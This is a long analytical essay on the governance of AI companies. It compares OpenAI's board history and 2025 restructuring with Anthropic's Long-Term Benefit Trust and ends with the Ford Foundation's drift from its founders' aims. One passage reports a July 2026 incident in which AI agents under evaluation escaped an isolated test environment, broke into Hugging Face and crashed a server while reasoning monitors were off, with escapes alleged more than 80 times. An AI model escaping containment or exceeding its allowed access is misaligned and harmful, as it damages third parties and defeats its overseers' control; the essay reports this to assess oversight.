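### Two accounts of the same decision

Toner explained the decision on the podcast The TED AI Show in May 2024, saying that Altman had for years withheld information from the board or misrepresented it. By her account, the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, Altman did not tell them that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and he several times gave them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said that Altman had tried to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. In The Economist that month, she and McCauley concluded that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand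 the pressure of profit incentives".

The company's account of Altman's removal rests on a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed members of the old board. They found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also faulted the old board for moving fast, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

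The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Directors who think the chief executive misleads them cannot oversee safety, even if they have no concerns about a particular model. WilmerHale's finding rules out the popular story that the board had discovered something frightening in the lab. But the public can't tell from it whether Altman was honest enough to stay, because the new directors published only a summary and the old ones never released the memo or the evidence behind it.

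The board lost several people who took AI risk seriously because of the crisis, and their successors saw what dismissing the CEO could lead to. But it is easy to read too much into the crisis as evidence of drift from the mission, because it reveals little about what the successors wanted.

### The 2025 structure

In December 2024 the new board proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. A public benefit corporation would have run the business, and the nonprofit would have become a charity working on health care, education and science. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, had to decide whether to object. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits "engagement and prompting" by the two officials for the later change of plan. In a letter to California in May 2025, OpenAI (2025)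 described the change as its directors' own decision, made after deliberation and talks with civic leaders and both offices.

The final structure took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received 26% of OpenAI Group PBC, the operating company. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N, with the sole right to appoint the company's directors. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, pointed out that the Foundation would keep this control even if it sold its whole 26% stake. The Foundation can also give up the Class N shares if its own directors decide to.

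Shareholders other than the Foundation have limited power to remove directors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) reports that a two-thirds shareholder vote can dismiss a company director, though the other shareholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted its 26% against a dismissal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to favour it. Even if the dismissal succeeded, the Foundation would choose the replacement.

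The weak point is that the Foundation and the company have nearly the same board. In late 2026, the company's board consisted of nine of the Foundation's eleven directors, all with votes. OpenAI said the overlap was meant to "avoid fragmented governance". The Foundation formally appoints the company's directors, but in practice these nine people appoint themselves, including Altman, whom they oversee.

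A director who sits on both boards owes a duty to the mission at the Foundation, but at the company must normally balance the public benefit against the interests of shareholders and others the company affects. The California memorandum requires annual training on the difference, given by the company's own compliance officer and outside lawyers. Not For Private Gain doubted that even well-meaning directors could consistently keep the two roles apart. It warned that if these directors were loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to appoint the company's board would mean very little.

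The exception is safety and security, where the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests. A Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board has what the memorandum calls an "effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area. It can halt a release even when the model meets the company's risk thresholds. If Larkfield had adopted the same rule, its second board could not lawfully have considered the $3 billion when deciding what to do about the hospital finding. It could still have argued that a delay would help a less careful competitor, because that argument concerns the mission.

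The September 2024 document that defines the committee's authority in detail is not public, so outsiders cannot tell exactly what counts as a safety decision. The Foundation also has a financial interest. Besides its existing stake, it will receive more shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. Not For Private Gain warned that this could favour speed when caution would serve the public better.

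### Did OpenAI separate the boards in time?

Both states required the chair of the safety committee to stay off the company's board. Kolter, the chair, has done so and attends the board's meetings as an observer. The states also required a second director to serve only on the Foundation's board within a year of the restructuring, by late October 2026.

In early September nobody had taken that role. On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano would join its board and its safety committee and serve as a non-voting observer at the company. The advocacy site *OpenAI Report Card* counts this as meeting the requirement about six weeks before the deadline, but calls it the bare minimum.

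That is right under Delaware's wording but may not be under California's. Delaware asked only that the Foundation have at least two directors who do not serve on the company's board, and it now does. Under California's memorandum, "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the committee's chair will serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano qualifies if "current" means at the deadline, but not if it means in October 2025, when OpenAI signed. In the latter case, one of the directors on both boards should have left the company's board. OpenAI seemed to read the word the second way at first, since it promised that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board.

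Whether OpenAI moves an existing director or adds new ones affects the balance of votes. Moving one of the eight directors of early 2026 to the Foundation's board alone would have left six people on both boards and two on only the Foundation's. OpenAI instead added two people to both boards and one to only the Foundation's, so the number serving on both rose from seven to nine.

| Condition on directors | Position in late 2026 |
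|---|---|
| The safety committee's chair stays off the company board | Met |
| A second Foundation director stays off it within a year | Met in Delaware's wording, disputable in California's |
| Most company directors are independent | Met if only managers count as insiders, disputed otherwise |
| The company's audit, pay and nominating committees have only independent members | Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation in September |

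Independence is the loosest of these conditions. The memorandum bars independent directors from having any relationship that could compromise their judgement, but it lets the company's board decide who qualifies. Altman is the only manager on the board, but Taylor, the chair, runs Sierra, which *OpenAI Report Card* lists as an OpenAI partner. According to the same site, Altman and D'Angelo each own shares in Cerebras, a chipmaker that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the restructuring. Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties to semiconductor* that EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of groups critical of OpenAI, had asked California to investigate the deal.

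These ties mean that several directors may gain when OpenAI buys more chips or sells more software, and a three-month delay to a model can hold up both the purchases and the sales. D'Angelo is also on the safety committee. The ties don't show that anyone voted wrongly.

### The appointments of 2026

In July 2026 Vélez, who founded the digital bank Nubank, and Vince, chief executive of the bank BNY, joined both of OpenAI's boards. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) linked the choice to a possible stock market listing in 2027. *OpenAI 董事會迎金融界雙雄 強化 AI 應用與治理* (康, 2026) reported a different reason from Taylor, who said their experience would help OpenAI serve more businesses and people around the world and spread the benefits of AI. Vince was once chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs, so he has at least some experience of thinking about rare and expensive disasters.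 Both run companies that OpenAI features as customers on its website.

Christiano, a very different kind of director, led OpenAI's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop a standard method for training language models on human feedback. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and joined the US government's centre for testing AI, where he remains an adviser. He has promised to recuse himself there from anything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. When he joined the board, Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, Сизов (2026) reported in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*.

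A board that no longer cared about safety would be unlikely to pick someone who says this in public. The appointment is also an example of a safety specialist joining a board where such specialists are a minority, which is how they regain lost seats in the replacement model. But it came under a legal deadline and seven weeks after the worst safety incident in OpenAI's history, so it doesn't show whom the directors would choose without those pressures.

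Christiano and Kolter, the board's two specialists in AI safety, are the only directors without a vote at the company. This arrangement is there to keep their duty to the mission free of any duty to shareholders. But if the company's board argues about the budget for safety research, or about whether to keep Altman, they can speak but not vote. At the Foundation, they have two of the eleven votes.

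Shortly before Christiano's appointment, Not For Private Gain reviewed the twenty conditions and judged that OpenAI had complied with five and presumably with eight more. It considered three potentially breached: the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions, the promise of staff and resources for the nonprofit, and the independent majority. Of the rest, one was partly met, one was uncertain and two were not yet due. The group found no public sign that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The safety committee consists of part-time directors. Taylor had testified that spring that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization", and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

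This scorecard comes from a campaign group, and much of it treats silence as evidence of a problem. OpenAI has defended its conduct against similar criticism elsewhere. When California sued the Foundation and the company in November 2026 over the July incident, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit singled out the company for a problem every major lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to detailed technical reports and stronger safeguards since the incident.

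### Has the mission drifted?

The wording of the mission shows little about whether OpenAI's mission changed. The reference to safety disappeared from the description in a tax filing, but *OpenAI Report Card* says that OpenAI dropped safety from the mission itself during the restructuring. The memorandum kept the purpose in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which is the legally important text, and required the company to adopt the same mission. OpenAI's competitors also use much the same language, and Lévesque (2026) observes in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that leading AI companies all claim to "benefit humanity".

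In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI promised that if a careful, value-aligned project comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. If a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, the clause allows OpenAI to relax its own requirements, provided that it says so publicly and judges that overall risk won't rise much. The two texts don't contradict each other, since the Charter covers a careful rival and the clause a careless one. Still, OpenAI's planning has shifted from when it might have to stop, which concerned the directors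 in 2018, to how it can keep going.

OpenAI's safety decisions since 2023 have been mixed. Testing seems to have become shorter. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers had about six months with GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, but that some now had only days with new models. OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient. The company has also closed four safety teams, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. The first was the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 and announced a new safety committee less than ten days later (Fortune, 2024). The committee included Altman and could only make recommendations.

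That committee is also the best evidence against drift, because it clearly gives the newer board more formal control over releases than the board that dismissed Altman had. By the end of September 2024, Altman had left the committee, Kolter had become its chair, and it could delay a release. It has since formally asked for two delays. The earlier board had no comparable committee and, if Toner is right, did not know that ChatGPT was coming.

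The July 2026 incident tested how far that control extends. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the events leading up to it. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched the server and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. The monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on these evaluations, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models had carried out the attack.

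The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet decided whether that is fair. Whether the directors knew matters more to the question of mission drift. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the safety committee about the earlier escapes. If nobody had, the failure was in the flow of information, the same complaint Toner made about the old board. If the committee knew and let the evaluations continue, that would be much stronger evidence that priorities had changed.

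Competition explains much of this as well as board turnover does. Agents from Anthropic and Meta have also gained access to other organisations' systems during tests, though Not For Private Gain describes OpenAI's case as the most serious. Those companies have different boards, so the turnover at OpenAI cannot be the whole cause. Competitive pressure also came before the turnover. Several of OpenAI's senior researchers left in 2020 and 2021 to found Anthropic, largely over how OpenAI was handling safety, when Toner and the directors who served with her were in office or about to join.

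OpenAI's response since July looks more cautious. It slowed some of its training, and in November 2026 it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would evaluate its models and safeguards from within. But in September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused it of releasing new models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

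The old and new directors can be compared most clearly on OpenAI's structure, because both needed to raise much more money. In 2019 the board, which then included Karnofsky, McCauley and Sutskever, decided that OpenAI needed billions of dollars for computing power. It created a for-profit subsidiary, capped investors' returns and left the nonprofit in full control. A board full of founders and safety advocates had made a large departure from the founding promise of research free from any need for financial return. In December 2024, when only Altman and one other director remained from the 2019 board, the board needed far more money and proposed removing both the caps and the nonprofit's control.

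OpenAI argued that investors at this scale wanted ordinary shares and a simpler structure, and some had made their money conditional on a restructuring. The need for capital is therefore a good explanation for dropping the caps, and the old board might well have done the same. It explains ending the nonprofit's control less well. Two attorneys general insisted on keeping that control, and within a year the value of the Foundation's stake had risen from about $130 billion to nearly $200 billion, so investors evidently accepted the nonprofit's control. The directors in 2024 may have believed that investors wouldn't, but they were ready to give up their main legal safeguard for the mission before anyone had shown that they had to.

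## How does Anthropic's trust choose directors and its own successors?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can elect most of the company's directors. It has seats for five trustees, who own no shares in Anthropic and do not serve on its board. At OpenAI, by contrast, nine people sit on both the Foundation's board and the company board that it appoints. The LTBT's trustees also choose their own successors, so Anthropic's mission will depend on their judgement long after its founders have left.

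### The 2023 design

In 2021, Anthropic wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the documents for its first large funding round and gave it the right to elect a director starting in 2023. Before then, Anthropic considered candidates and had outside lawyers look for weaknesses in the plan. In 2023, the committee became a trust and received a new class of stock, Class T, which carries the power to elect and remove directors.

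The trust was to gain its power in stages, electing one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised it a majority within four years. The delay gave Anthropic a chance to correct mistakes in an untested arrangement. Anthropic also thought a young company works best when few people have to agree, and that outside checks matter more once its products affect many people.

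Anthropic created the trust partly because it expected AI to have enormous externalities, which are costs and benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. For example, a patient at a hospital whose network goes down because of an AI model has no contract with the model's developer, and so can't demand better terms as its customers, workers and suppliers can. Anthropic thought that directors who answer only to stockholders would give these effects too little weight.

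Anthropic did not expect trustees to take part in ordinary business decisions, where it saw little conflict between revenue and public benefit. It intended the trust for rare decisions with extreme consequences. For example, trustees could choose directors who give managers a reason to check a new model for catastrophic risks, even if a rival might then launch first.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. According to Morley and colleagues, sitting trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views before appointing a new trustee, but the trustees make the decision. The chief executive can therefore argue for or against candidates who, if appointed, would help choose the directors who oversee the chief executive.

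The designers limited terms to one year so that trustees would face regular review by their colleagues. If a simple majority decides, three trustees who agree could replace the other two within a year. They could use this power to remove colleagues who had lost interest in safety or, if they had lost interest themselves, colleagues who still objected.

Trustees can ask the company for any information or resources reasonably related to the trust's purpose. The company can refuse some requests, for instance to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense. It must also warn the trust before certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), cites two examples of such actions from the charter, the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of most of the company's shares.

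### Who has served as a trustee

| Trustee | Background | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Global health, charity evaluation | 2023 | – |
| Kanika Bahl | Global health charity | 2023 | By October 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Nonprofit management | 2023 | By October 2026 |
| Jason Matheny | Policy research, head of the RAND Corporation | 2023 | December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment research | 2023 | April 2024 |
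| Richard Fontaine | National security | June 2025 | – |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Law, regulation, international affairs | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economics, former head of the Federal Reserve | July 2026 | – |
| Christopher Stubbs | Physics, scientific advice to government | October 2026 | – |

Five people have left Anthropic's five-seat trust in about three years. A typical S&P 500 board would take about 14 years to have as many departures as it has seats. The trust is therefore an unusually early test of succession. Shah is the only remaining trustee whom Anthropic's board chose.

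Most of the trustees' known reasons for leaving were unrelated to disagreements over safety. Matheny left to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Christiano left for the US government's AI safety institute and now helps oversee Anthropic's main competitor.

Cuéllar's departure is more awkward. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the former California Supreme Court justice left the trust after seven months to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. A trustee who hopes for a senior job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its founders, and a ban on owning shares doesn't remove that reason. No public evidence shows that such a hope influenced Cuéllar's decisions, but later trustees now know that the move is possible.

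Cuéllar's exit also left the trust with two empty seats. From August until Stubbs joined in October, three people (Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke) could elect most of the board of a company worth more than a trillion dollars. One seat was still vacant in late October.

The trustees' backgrounds have changed too. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists four kinds of expertise the trust should have: AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Fontaine, Bernanke and Shah cover the last three, but none of the four current trustees made a career in AI safety. Christiano was the only alignment researcher among the original five, and he left within a year of the public announcement.

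The stated reasons for later appointments support the same conclusion. When Cuéllar joined, Shah said the trust needed people who understood geopolitical competition. In Anthropic (2026), co-founder Daniela Amodei praised Bernanke's ability to help the company anticipate how AI affects workers and economies. She said Stubbs had followed the evidence even when it went against the prevailing wisdom in physics, a good quality in anyone who may have to disagree with a chief executive.

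Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. That fairly describes the trustees' careers, but a change in professional background does not by itself show a change in priorities. Bernanke studied how banking crises spread and then led a central bank through one, so he may be more willing than most engineers to accept sacrifices to guard against a rare disaster. A safety researcher could share the founders' belief that Anthropic has to build leading models to make AI safer.

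The lack of specialists matters more for what trustees can find out. If Larkfield's trustees received the report on the hospital test, a physicist and an economist could ask sensible questions, but they might not notice that the testers had left out the most worrying experiment. They would have to rely on the company's staff or hire someone independent. Trustees have a right to ask for missing information, but they need some idea of what is missing before they can use it.

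### The directors it has chosen

In May 2024, the trust elected its first director, Jay Kreps, who ran the data software company Confluent. At about the same time, Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, left the board. No AI safety researcher has joined the board since.

| Director | Background | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | Data software | May 2024 | May 2026 |
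| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | May 2025 | – |
| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, former White House official | February 2026 | – |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | April 2026 | – |

Anthropic announced Liddell's appointment without saying who had made it. loops worked out that it was the trust, because other stockholders had already filled the seats they controlled. The remaining directors are Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela, the president and board chair; and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital.

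When Narasimhan joined, the trust had chosen four of the seven directors, the majority Anthropic had promised by 2027. That majority lasted about a month, until Kreps resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops. The seat was still empty when Anthropic filed to sell shares in late October.

Kreps's departure left an empty seat and a board of three directors chosen by the trust and three others. loops found that under the charter in force in early October, the chief executive breaks a tie if he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the vote. The two Amodeis and Razavi could therefore have won a vote against all three of the trust's directors. The trust could have restored its majority at any time that summer by electing someone, and loops urged it to.

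The trust had been slow before. In 2024, one commenter discussing the critical post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quoted a schedule that gave the trust a second board seat that July. Hastings, its second director, joined ten months later. The year-long search for the first trustees suggests that careful recruitment takes time. Candidates must also be free of ties to competitors, customers and suppliers, which rules out many people who know the industry. But a trust that leaves a seat open for months gives up votes on the board, and outsiders can't tell whether it is being careful or inattentive.

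All of Anthropic's outside directors joined after Dario Amodei became chief executive in 2021, so all are co-opted by Coles and colleagues' definition. This is less worrying than at an ordinary company because the trust chose Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan. Their seats would depend on the chief executive's goodwill only if the trustees' judgement did. Coles and colleagues studied no companies with such a trust, so their results can't show how much difference it makes.

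According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. Narasimhan has relevant experience running a business that cannot sell a drug until regulators have seen evidence from trials. Neither has a background in machine learning, unlike Kolter and Christiano, who sit on OpenAI's equivalent committee.

### The rules after the stock market listing

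Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. When the offering closed on 20 November, investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), for a total of about $93.5 billion. The listing created two new classes of stock and changed who elects the directors that the trust doesn't choose.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | One per share | Yes |
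| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The trust, which holds the only share | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the total on general matters, including the other three directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

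The rules for filling the board work as follows:

1. The trust uses its Class T share to elect four of the seven directors.
2. The founders use their Class F share to elect the other three. They can outvote all the other stockholders combined, however many shares Anthropic issues later.
3. One of the trust's four directors is a "designated" director. When the trust appoints this director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse its approval and send the decision to a vote of employees.
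4. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have belonged to their company for 90 days. The founders can also choose to end their control ten years after the listing.
5. After that, the board divides into three groups of similar size whose three-year terms end in different years.

*Anthropic上市在即* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, describes the designated-director rule. This rule matters most of the five for the trust's independence, because the trust has unrestricted control over only three seats. It needs the committee's approval or the employees' support for the fourth seat, which gives it a majority.

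Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on the nominating committee, which can object to the trust's choices. Nasdaq, where Anthropic is listed, normally requires independent directors to handle nominations. But Nasdaq exempts Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust controls the board, so Amodei can serve on the committee.

The founders cast their 50.1% collectively. Lichtenberg reports that if most of the remaining founders can't agree on how to use it, it follows the vote of the public's Class A shares. A split among the founders would therefore give ordinary investors a real say over three seats. Before the listing, investors had their own seat, which Razavi holds. The founders' vote now decides who fills that seat too.

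Founders keep their say even if they give away nearly all their shares. Each has about 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price, and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The pledge reduces what they stand to gain from an early release, but each would still keep about $4 billion at that price.

### Is the trust agreement public?

For three years, outsiders had only descriptions of the trust from the company and its lawyers. The critical 2024 post argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had never shown it could do anything stockholders disliked. On 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust as opaque and its terms as undisclosed.

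Four days later Anthropic published the trust agreement and the founders' agreement as exhibits to its listing documents. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, lists them among 33 exhibits. The complaint about secrecy is therefore partly out of date, though it was reasonable when Anthropic was asking the public to rely on the trust.

The four trustees who served in October 2026 will pick the fifth. According to Morley and colleagues, the main check on an individual trustee is the yearly vote by the other trustees. The trust can end if holders of 85% of the common stock vote to abolish it, or if it decides to withdraw with the board's approval, according to 凤凰网.

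The first route to abolishing the trust is hard to use. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a charitable fund, which implies a total of about 17 billion shares. If every common share counts equally towards the 85%, supporters of abolition need about 14.4 billion shares, and opponents need about 2.5 billion to block it. The seven founders together hold about 1.7 billion. They could block the attempt with help from holders of another 5% of the company, though that becomes harder as they give their shares away. Even if everyone who bought shares in the offering voted for abolition, they would have only about 7% of the total.

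The second route needs far fewer people. The trustees elect most of the directors, so trustees who no longer cared about the mission could fill the board with people who agreed with them and then withdraw. The OpenAI Foundation's directors can similarly decide to give up its special shares. Both arrangements protect the mission much better from outside investors than from the trustees and the foundation's directors.

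### A case: replacing a designated director

Suppose testers find that a new Anthropic model, like Larkfield's, has a weakness that could let an attacker into a hospital's network. All seven seats on the board are full. Three of the trust's directors want to delay the release by three months. The designated director sides with the three directors whom the founders elected, and the board votes four to three to release the model. The trustees think the designated director gives safety too little weight and decide to elect someone else.

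If the nominating committee approves the trust's proposal to remove a director, the director leaves. But Daniela Amodei may think the director made a reasonable decision and the trust is punishing an honest disagreement. If the committee refuses, Anthropic's employees decide, presumably by voting their Class E shares. The co-founders hold none of these shares, so they can try to persuade the employees but cannot vote with them.

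If the employees back the committee, the director stays and the release stands. The trust can replace any of its other three directors, but they already agree with it. It could bypass the vote by alleging misconduct. But a careful decision that the trustees dislike isn't misconduct, and the director could presumably challenge a false accusation.

If the employees back the trust, the director leaves the board, and the remaining directors are split three to three. The committee can also refuse the trust's replacement, which would send a second question to the employees. If the new charter keeps the old rule, the chief executive would break ties in the meantime, so the company could release the model anyway. The trust regains its majority only when a new director takes the seat.

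All of this could easily take longer than three months. The trust is therefore poorly suited to stopping a particular release, but more useful for changing how the board decides on later ones. Directors who know that the trust might replace them may also be more cautious from the start. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, because the trust would never have to act.

Employees would have reasons to vote either way. Most probably own shares or options, so a delay could cost them money, but many also joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. If the person breaking into the hospital is a tester and nobody has been harmed, a popular chief executive may find it easy to persuade them that the trustees are overreacting. After a real attack, the trustees would probably be more persuasive.

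The same procedure could protect the mission if the trustees drifted from it. Suppose a later group of trustees wants faster growth and tries to remove a designated director who keeps voting for delays. A founder on the nominating committee could object and ask the employees to keep the director. The rule makes the fourth seat harder to change whether the change would help or harm the mission, so it helps only if the trustees drift and the founders and staff do not.

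### Does the trust have enough power?

Together, the founders and employees can keep a designated director whom the trust wants to remove, or block one whom it wants to appoint, but they can't choose that director themselves or affect the trust's other three. Mowshowitz therefore slightly overstates their formal power in arguing that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' help. But if the trust can never complete its majority, it doesn't control the board in practice.

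The trust also has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Sources disagree about what else it can do. Bilanz describes it as able to block important company decisions, but loops, who worked from the text of the charter before the listing, found only a right to advance notice, which is much weaker than a veto but would let the trust act through its directors. The charter is the better guide to the rules at that time.

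It is unclear who would decide whether to release a dangerous model. Anthropic's board can order a delay, as any Delaware board can. But the law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he didn't think he had seen an explicit rule in the listing documents requiring managers to defer to the board on such questions. OpenAI is stronger on this point, because its safety committee has written authority to halt a release. But Anthropic has a stronger process for choosing directors, since the people who choose them don't sit on the board themselves.

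Frazier also called the trust "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He said the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or make people doubt the trustees' independence. It could do both, because the founders had good reason to pick people who shared their concern about AI, and those people may also share the founders' view that Anthropic must keep up with its rivals. Such trustees would be independent of investors but would still find it hard to tell the founders that the company should slow down.

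Freedom from investors doesn't remove commercial pressure, either. The trustees own no shares, so this pressure doesn't affect their own finances, but the company they oversee still has to pay its bills. Rijo's account of the exhibits includes a contract that lets Google tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. A director elected by the trust would have to weigh the risk that a three-month delay could make the company miss such a target against the hospital's patients.

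Supporters of the trust's design can point to OpenAI. Fortune (2026) described a paper arguing that directors meant to guard a mission can harm both investors and the mission, with OpenAI's 2023 board as its main example. On this view, the danger is a few people with great power, little information and nobody to answer to. Anthropic's trustees must consult the company, face re-election every year and need some support for their fourth director. These constraints would make a sudden mistake less likely.

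The employee vote also addresses a problem that OpenAI's directors ignored, which is that staff can overrule a board by threatening to leave. Anthropic's staff could do the same, whatever the charter allowed, but a dispute over one seat would now go to a ballot, where the trustees could make their case before anyone resigned. A trust that won such a vote would be in a much better position than OpenAI's directors were on the Sunday after they dismissed Altman. However, the ballot covers only one board seat and would not protect the trust's directors if they tried to replace Dario Amodei as chief executive.

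The argument for trustees from many fields is also fairly strong. Anthropic's models affect wars, elections, jobs and medical research, and five alignment researchers would know little about most of these. A central banker, a physicist, a security expert and a health charity's chief executive are less likely to share a blind spot. This argument favors having one or two safety specialists among the five trustees over having none, and the trustees could easily add one by filling the vacant seat.

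Outsiders still have little evidence of how the trustees use their power. Anthropic's Public Benefit Report (2026), which the company plans to publish every year, ends with a commentary from the trust. Hearing from the trustees directly is useful, but the commentary is not a record of their decisions. Outsiders would learn more from knowing which candidates the trustees rejected, whether they have ever declined to re-elect a colleague, and what they asked prospective directors about a case like the hospital test.

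The founders' presence makes the trust's own priorities even harder to judge. While Dario and Daniela Amodei run the company and help elect three directors, a cautious decision could come from them, the trust's directors or both. KSL reports that the listing documents describe the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Once fewer than three founders remain, public stockholders will elect three directors and the trust will elect four. The staggered terms would then slow changes in the stockholders' seats.

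If the founders give up control ten years after the listing, they will do so in late 2036. At the rate of its first three years, the trust will have replaced its members about three more times by then. Shah and everyone who helped choose Bernanke or Stubbs may be gone, and nobody who was at Anthropic in 2023 will have helped select the trustees who take over.

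## Did charitable foundations keep their founders' aims, and should they have?

Many charitable foundations have outlived everyone who chose their first trustees. A foundation is a charity that makes grants from money a donor has given it. It has no shareholders, and its board usually appoints its own new members. Unless it owns a business, it also has no product to launch and no investors to satisfy. If foundations' aims changed anyway, commercial pressure can't be the only cause of mission drift.

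### The Ford Foundation

Edsel Ford, son of the carmaker Henry Ford, set up the Ford Foundation in 1936 with $25,000. According to the foundation's own history, the charter dedicated its money to "scientific, educational and charitable purposes, all for the public welfare".

The family also wanted to keep control of the Ford Motor Company. Kienker (2013), in *The Henry Ford*, reconstructed their plan from the family's and the foundation's archives. Without a foundation, the heirs would have owed about $321 million in inheritance tax and would have had to sell their shares. By leaving nonvoting shares to the foundation, the family cut the tax to about $42 million and kept the voting shares.

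The Ford Foundation's first three trustees were the Ford Motor Company's treasurer, the family's lawyer and Henry Ford's son Edsel. By the time Edsel died in 1943, the foundation had given away $8.6 million, including $6.8 million to Henry Ford's museum complex in Dearborn, Michigan. Kienker concludes that Henry and Edsel meant the foundation to go on supporting the museum after they died. But neither wrote this into a will or the charter.

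Henry Ford died in 1947, and his and Edsel's bequests made the foundation the largest in the world. Edsel's son, Henry Ford II, now led it. In 1948 he asked a lawyer, Rowan Gaither, to study what it should do with the money. That year he also signed a document giving up control of the foundation, according to Philanthropy Daily's *Joel Fleishman Muddies the Waters of Philanthropic History* (2018). He later told Congress that with so much money it would "hardly be right for one family to have the decision".

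In 1950 the trustees amended the foundation's articles to end the family's control. By then the board included the dean of Harvard Business School, the head of General Electric and the chairman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Gaither's report proposed work on peace, democracy, the economy, education and human behaviour. Henry Ford's widow died that autumn, and within six weeks the foundation sent the museum about $5 million, which it intended as a final grant. The foundation closed its Michigan programme in 1953 and moved its headquarters to New York.

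| Date | Fords on the board | Main grants |
|---|---|---|
| 1936 | 1 of 3 | The family's museum and hospital |
| September 1950 | 2 of 8 | The same, with a national programme about to start |
| Mid-1950s | 2 of 16 | Education and international development |
| 1976 | 1 of 14 | Civil rights, women's organisations, public interest law |

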